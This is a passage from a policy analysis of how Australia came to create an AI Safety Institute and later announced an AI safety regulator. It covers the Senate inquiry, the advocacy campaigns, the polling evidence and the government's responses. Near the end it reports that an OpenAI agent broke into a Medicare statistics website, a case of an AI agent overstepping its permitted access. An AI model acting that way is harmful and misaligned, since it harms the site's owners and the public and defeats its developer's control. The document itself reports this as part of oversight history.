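The third recommendation was to put general-purpose AI on that list. For this, the committee relied heavily on its own dealings with Amazon, Meta and Google. Amazon confirmed that it used a limited number of recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, to improve the service, but would not disclose specific sources of training data. Meta said it had trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer when asked whether it had also used private messages from WhatsApp and Messenger. When the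 committee gave Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied users' data for training, the company replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred senators to its privacy policy.

The majority concluded from this evidence, and from complaints about copyright and market power, that developers of general-purpose models needed stricter rules on testing, transparency and accountability. It thought any company rich enough to build such a model could afford to comply.

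Catastrophic risk played a smaller part in the reasoning. The majority accepted that frontier models might be able to help design chemical weapons, and it called preventing catastrophic uses a key consideration for regulation. But it did not list this danger among its specific reasons for treating general-purpose AI as high-risk.

The recommendations were close to what SARA's respondents wanted, but the majority never cited public opinion as a reason for them, and its argument did not depend on paragraph 2.149. The survey may still have reassured individual senators that a new law would be popular, but nothing in their stated reasons shows that it did.

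### Pocock, the Greens and the institute

None of the 13 recommendations called for an AI Safety Institute, although the committee had noted the support for one. Pocock (2024) added the proposal in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*. He agreed with all the majority's recommendations but wanted some to go "further, faster". He asked the government to introduce a law on mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period and to fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget.

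Pocock based his case for the centre on Sadler's testimony, which he quoted, and cited no survey. Australia already had a National AI Centre, but its job was to help businesses adopt AI, and Sadler argued that this competed with safety. Sadler wanted a separate institute, like Britain's, to concentrate on the dangers of the next generation of models.

This is the clearest link in the inquiry between an advocate and a recommendation. Sadler made the argument, and Pocock asked him for details and then quoted him in support of the proposal. This is evidence that Good Ancestors influenced one senator, but much weaker evidence that SARA did. Sadler was not the only influence, since Microsoft had also supported an institute and Pocock was already concerned that the industry minister was creating temporary advisory bodies instead of a permanent one.

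In their additional comments, the Australian Greens complained that the report's focus on high-risk AI neglected everyday uses. They proposed a national AI strategy but did not ask for an institute. Their only claim about public opinion was that the community mistrusted automated decisions. They cited no survey for this, but pointed to Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully demanded welfare repayments based on automated calculations.

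### The Coalition's case against a new Act

In *Dissenting report*, the two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, described unprecedented risks from AI to cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions. They accused the government of doing "absolutely nothing" about these risks in the two years since ChatGPT's release. That was an exaggeration, because the department had already published a voluntary standard and consulted on mandatory rules.

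The senators did not rule out an AI Act, but thought parliament should pass one only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amending existing laws could not. Three industry and professional bodies had told the inquiry that financial, corporate, privacy and consumer law already covered many uses of AI. The senators argued that an Act would inevitably reduce private-sector productivity when Australia's productivity was hardly growing.

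They also saw no need for the majority's list of high-risk uses, because they thought good enough principles would already cover every dangerous use, including dangerous general-purpose models. The argument is logically sound, but a business still has to work out what the principles mean, and the majority had proposed the examples to reduce that uncertainty.

McGrath and Reynolds cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. These are estimates of what AI might contribute in total. Weighing an AI Act requires estimates of how much of that gain the Act would prevent and how much harm it would avoid. The senators gave neither, and the majority gave neither for its own proposal.

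### The government's reply in 2026

The government took about 16 months to reply. In the meantime, at least one other member of parliament used SARA. In November 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent in the House of Representatives, published her own discussion paper, *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*, which was not part of any parliamentary inquiry. She wrote that 9 in 10 Australians wanted their country to play a leading role in governing AI internationally, and linked the figure to the SARA team's 2024 article. Support for international leadership is not quite the same as support for an institute.

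The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026. It gave a single answer to the three recommendations on regulation, several on workplaces and automated decisions, and two of Pocock's, and did not state which it accepted. Its approach would still be based on existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, employment and discrimination. It promised to watch for new risks and act where necessary, and gave examples such as a planned duty on technology companies to prevent online harm. It did not commit to an AI Act or to treating general-purpose models as high-risk.

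This was less than even the option the majority had rejected as too weak. It put the Labor government closer to the Coalition's dissent than to the Labor-chaired committee's report.

Pocock's proposal did better. The government had provided $29.8 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, for an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, advise ministers and regulators, and work with similar bodies abroad. Sadler had recommended Britain's institute as the model. According to Chaney's paper, Britain spends £66 million a year on it, well over ten times the Australian institute's annual funding.

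Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had made a submission to the inquiry. He welcomed the institute, but wrote in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that he thought the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk.

The Australian Government's response referred to public trust but cited no survey. It said the institute would not be a regulator, although SARA's respondents had wanted a regulator. The institute can test an AI model and warn ministers about it, but has no power of its own to stop a company from selling the model.

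## The campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute

Campaigners already wanted a public body to test AI models before SARA was published. In 2023, Good Ancestors asked the government for a lab to assess and build safe models, and the SARA team proposed an "AI safety lab" when it published its results in March 2024. The team's proposal was best supported by the finding that respondents thought the government's first priority should be preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. This was good evidence of what Australians wanted the government to prevent, but it did not show that they thought a lab would prevent it.

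Two months later, in May 2024, Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, at a summit in South Korea. Campaigners read it as a promise to "create or expand AI safety institutes". From then on they could accuse the government of breaking its word, an argument that didn't depend on survey results.

### From catastrophe to trust

In an August 2024 news release, the coalition Australians for AI Safety, which Good Ancestors coordinates, argued that the public feared catastrophe, citing SARA's finding that 80% thought AI risk should be a global priority. Greg Sadler also made an economic argument in the release, saying that the government would "fail to achieve its economic ambitions from AI" unless it could satisfy Australians that it was working to make AI safe. The release's nearest evidence for this was a Lowy Institute poll, which showed that people were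 wary of AI, but not that they avoided using it.

In November 2024 Sadler and Alexander Saeri, who co-wrote SARA, sat on the six-person committee that organised the first Australian AI Safety Forum, a two-day meeting at the University of Sydney. According to Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024), Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the industry department, opened the Forum. Its sponsors included Open Philanthropy, which also funds Good Ancestors. The Forum was about an international scientific report on advanced AI, and no survey figure is known to have played a part. It gave Saeri and Sadler direct contact with the department that would later house the institute.

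Good Ancestors led with the economic case in January 2025, when it asked the Treasury for $8–50 million a year for an institute. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) describes trust as the main factor restricting the use of AI, and says that 69% of Australians were apprehensive about AI, the highest level in the world. That claim matches a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which the campaign cited two months later. The ranking could not have come from SARA, which surveyed only Australians.

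The charity compared the cost of the institute with the total that AI might add to the economy, $45 billion to $600 billion a year by 2030. A better comparison is with the value the institute itself would add. On the least favourable of the charity's figures, a $50 million institute and a $45 billion gain, the institute would pay for itself if it increased the gain by about 0.1%. That is a small increase, but a poll about apprehension cannot show whether an institute would achieve it.

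Good Ancestors also used an estimate from the Tech Council that fast adoption would be worth 156% more a year than slow adoption. In its white paper, the charity presents what seems to be the same estimate as a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". This attributes the whole difference between fast and slow adoption to trust, although cost and a lack of skills also hold businesses back.

### The 2025 election

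On 24 March 2025 the coalition published an open letter asking the next government for an institute and an AI Act. The letter compared AI with aviation and argued that Australians were reluctant to use AI because the country had not yet built the systems that would make AI safe. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) used three SARA findings to show that the public wanted strong oversight: 8 in 10 wanted Australia to lead international governance of AI, 9 in 10 supported a new regulator, and preventing catastrophe was the top priority. It also cited the Ipsos survey to show that Australians were more nervous about AI than people in any other country surveyed.

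The SARA figure on a regulator was better evidence for the letter's demand for an AI Act than for its demand for an institute, because a regulator can punish companies, while an institute would study their products.

The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) also argued for an institute on security grounds. It warned that the United States was deregulating its technology companies, which made it less likely that anyone would deal with dangerous AI at its source, so Australia needed its own expertise and closer work with its other allies. The article added that an AI Act might become part of a trade dispute, while an institute would not. An industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had complained to the US government about Australia's proposed AI rules.

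On 30 April, days before the election, the coalition released a scorecard of the parties' positions. This time the polling came from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that only a third of Australians trusted AI systems and more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did not cite SARA, though it quoted Saeri as saying that the new research agreed with what had been known "since at least 2020".

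There were good reasons to use polls other than the 2024 SARA, which was mostly about risk and regulation and so offered little on trust. International surveys could show that Australians were unusually worried. These surveys were also more independent of the campaign than SARA, whose leaders, Saeri and Michael Noetel, appeared in the coalition's news releases as supporters of the institute.

The Greens, three small parties, Senator David Pocock and other independents fully supported both of the campaign's policies, an institute and an AI Act. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them. Neither Labor nor the Coalition, the two parties that could form a government, had committed to them. The Coalition criticised Labor for inaction but took no clear position, and the scorecard marked Labor's position with a question mark.

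Campaigners continued to warn about catastrophe while also making the argument about trust. The biggest change was the order in which they presented the two. Trust was an easier argument for a government that wanted people to use AI.

### The announcement of November 2025

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced the institute on 25 November 2025. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) states that the institute's purpose was to capture the economic benefits of AI while protecting Australians from its harms. The technology was changing quickly, so the government needed a permanent source of expertise.

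The institute would assess new AI models, publish research and work with its counterparts abroad. It would also help regulators, advise ministers where the law needed updating and have the "capability" to ensure that AI companies obeyed Australian law. Ayres and Charlton expected it to increase public confidence in AI and in the bodies that govern it, but they cited no survey.

At the press conference that day, Charlton said the government had promised in Seoul to set up an institute and was now "delivering on that commitment". Ayres said officials had been working on the design for several months. The institute would operate from his department, and its budget would appear in the mid-year economic update. Charlton argued that any rules written now would be out of date within a year, whereas an institute could keep learning.

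In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025), a journalist asked the minister about a union survey of finance workers who were worried about AI. The minister replied that Australians were apprehensive about AI but were also "big adopters" of it, which he saw as a contradiction. His answer is hard to reconcile with the campaign's argument that distrust was keeping people from using AI.

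### Did the institute answer public demand?

Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) said the government's decision to create the institute responded to "public demand" and cited that month's SARA survey. The survey had found low trust in technology companies, and 90% of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks.

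These results are very unlikely to have caused the decision. The survey's technical report is dated 26 November, the day after the announcement, and officials had already spent months on the design. The researchers could have shown the government early results, but there is no evidence that they did. SARA 2024 came out early enough to influence the decision, but it had found support for a regulator, an idea the government was about to abandon.

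The 90% figure is also a weak measure of demand. It includes anyone who would trust AI even slightly more, and the question did not ask respondents to weigh the institute against its cost or an alternative. People can expect a new safety body to be reassuring without having wanted one beforehand, so the result is better evidence that the institute would be popular than that the public had asked for it.

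In SafeAI's poll two months after the announcement, only 9% of respondents had heard of the institute or the National AI Plan. The institute had not yet opened, so the figure doesn't reflect on its work. But the institute can hardly build trust in AI if people don't know it exists. The same poll found that Australians were using AI more than they had six months earlier, even as support for strict rules grew (Calabrese, 2026, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*).

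Other pressures explain the decision better. The Seoul commitment is the strongest explanation because Charlton himself gave it as a reason. UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, also linked the announcement to Australia's 2024 commitment to join the international network of AI safety institutes. Its co-director, Edward Santow, added that Australians had unusually low trust in AI and that the AI safety institute was a chance to act on their concerns. Public concern about AI may well have influenced the decision, but the government could have learned of it from any of several polls.

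Support also came from well beyond the AI safety movement. The Business Council of Australia and the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia had called for an institute, according to Australians for AI Safety. *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (Dudley-Nicholson, 2025) reported that Microsoft, unions and academics welcomed the announcement. There was no such agreement on an AI Act, which probably helps explain why the government chose the institute instead.

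Sadler credited the hundreds of people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted members of parliament. Their work kept attention on the unfulfilled promise for 18 months. The government might have kept the promise anyway, since most of its partners already had institutes and Australia would have stood out without one.

### The institute campaigners wanted and the one they got

The scorecard had called for a "well-funded, independent body" to test frontier models, research risks and advise the government. The government provided most of those functions, but with less independence and funding.

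| | What campaigners asked for | What the government created |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | An independent body | A part of the industry department |
| Testing | Tests of frontier models | Tests of frontier models, begun by July 2026 |
| Legal powers | Research and advice, with a separate AI Act to bind companies | Research and advice, without an AI Act |
| Staff | A leader focused on frontier safety, and highly sought-after specialists | A leader from AI ethics, and some in-house specialists |
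| Budget | $8–50 million a year | About $7.5 million a year |

The institute is not a statutory body, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources made clear when it advertised for a general manager. A statutory body has its own Act of parliament, so a minister cannot simply reorganise or close it. The institute lacks that protection, and it answers to a minister who is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow.

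When Pocock questioned him in June 2026, Ayres made the fair point that the British and Canadian institutes also sit inside government departments (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*). Campaigners had often cited Britain's institute as the model, and its example suggests that money and skilled staff may matter more than formal independence.

The institute's lack of legal powers was partly what campaigners had planned. They wanted it to provide expertise while an AI Act imposed duties on companies, but they got only the institute. Charlton defended the omission by saying that AI would be in "every single part of our economy", according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The institute would spot new risks, and existing agencies would deal with them. That works if an existing agency has power over the company responsible, which is often doubtful for foreign developers.

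The institute's funding came close to the minimum the campaign had sought, though it got only $3.5 million in its first financial year. By Dudley-Nicholson's figures, Britain spends about 16 times Australia's annual average, or about six times as much per person, since Britain has roughly two and a half times as many people. Canada's $50 million over five years is much closer to the Australian figure.

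The budget also affects whom the institute can hire. Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with AI safety and policy expertise in late 2025, and over half said that funding below $10 million a year would put them off working there. Ninety per cent said the same of an overly bureaucratic culture, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and people who care about AI safety have a reason to press for a bigger budget. Even so, the institute's funding was below the $10 million threshold. Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (April 2026) proposed $100 million a year.

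### Frontier risks or everyday harms

Noetel, who co-wrote SARA, wanted the institute's leader to concentrate on frontier AI and have credibility in Silicon Valley, because the institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. Saeri, his co-author, wanted the institute's mission to centre on risks that could cause severe or catastrophic harm.

The government chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher who also leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force. She started in May 2026. ABC News (2026) described her as an AI ethics specialist rather than a conventional technical specialist or former regulator. She had written rules for governments using AI and helped introduce an AI system on a military aircraft. This is relevant experience of managing AI inside large organisations, but not the Silicon Valley experience that Noetel had asked for.

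Under the National AI Plan, the institute must work on both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, and "downstream" harms to the people who encounter AI systems. For example, it might test whether a model can help design a weapon, or whether a recruitment tool discriminates against older applicants. Conroy planned to address immediate harms, especially to marginalised people, alongside frontier risks, according to a July 2026 analysis from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

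Even among the professionals Good Ancestors polled, only 31% shared Saeri's view that the institute should concentrate on catastrophic risks. Another 58% wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms, and 11% preferred broader harms alone. The argument for Saeri's view is that other agencies already handle privacy and discrimination, nobody else in the Australian government had the job of testing frontier models, and $7.5 million a year is a small budget to split between the two missions. However, Australians are already suffering from scams and unfair automated decisions, and an institute that ignored these harms might struggle to win the public trust that campaigners had promised it would build.

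### The institute's first months and the new regulator

The institute became operational on 2 June 2026, and the government again presented it as a way to strengthen trust, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. By July it had begun testing frontier systems and had arranged research with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. It had also finished a project with Gradient Institute on what can go wrong when several AI systems interact. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, lists this work but gives no test results.

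The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page describes joint tests with other countries and agreements to collaborate with frontier labs. It also lists the Australian AI Safety Forum, which Saeri and Sadler helped start, as an activity the institute sponsors.

On 18 June, 16 days after the institute opened, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own to complete a task. According to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September, when OpenAI reported it by email to a generic public inbox. No Australian rule specifically required AI companies to report such incidents, and the institute had no power to impose one.

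On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. He presented it as a response to the breach, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and allow independent assessments. They would also have to report incidents quickly, including cases where a model acted against its developer's intentions.

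White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reported that the regulator would work with the institute and could impose "significant" penalties. The government had yet to put the standards into law or decide the size of the penalties. If parliament passes the standards, Australia will have the regulator that 86% of SARA's respondents supported in 2024, although its duties will cover frontier companies rather than every high-risk use of AI.
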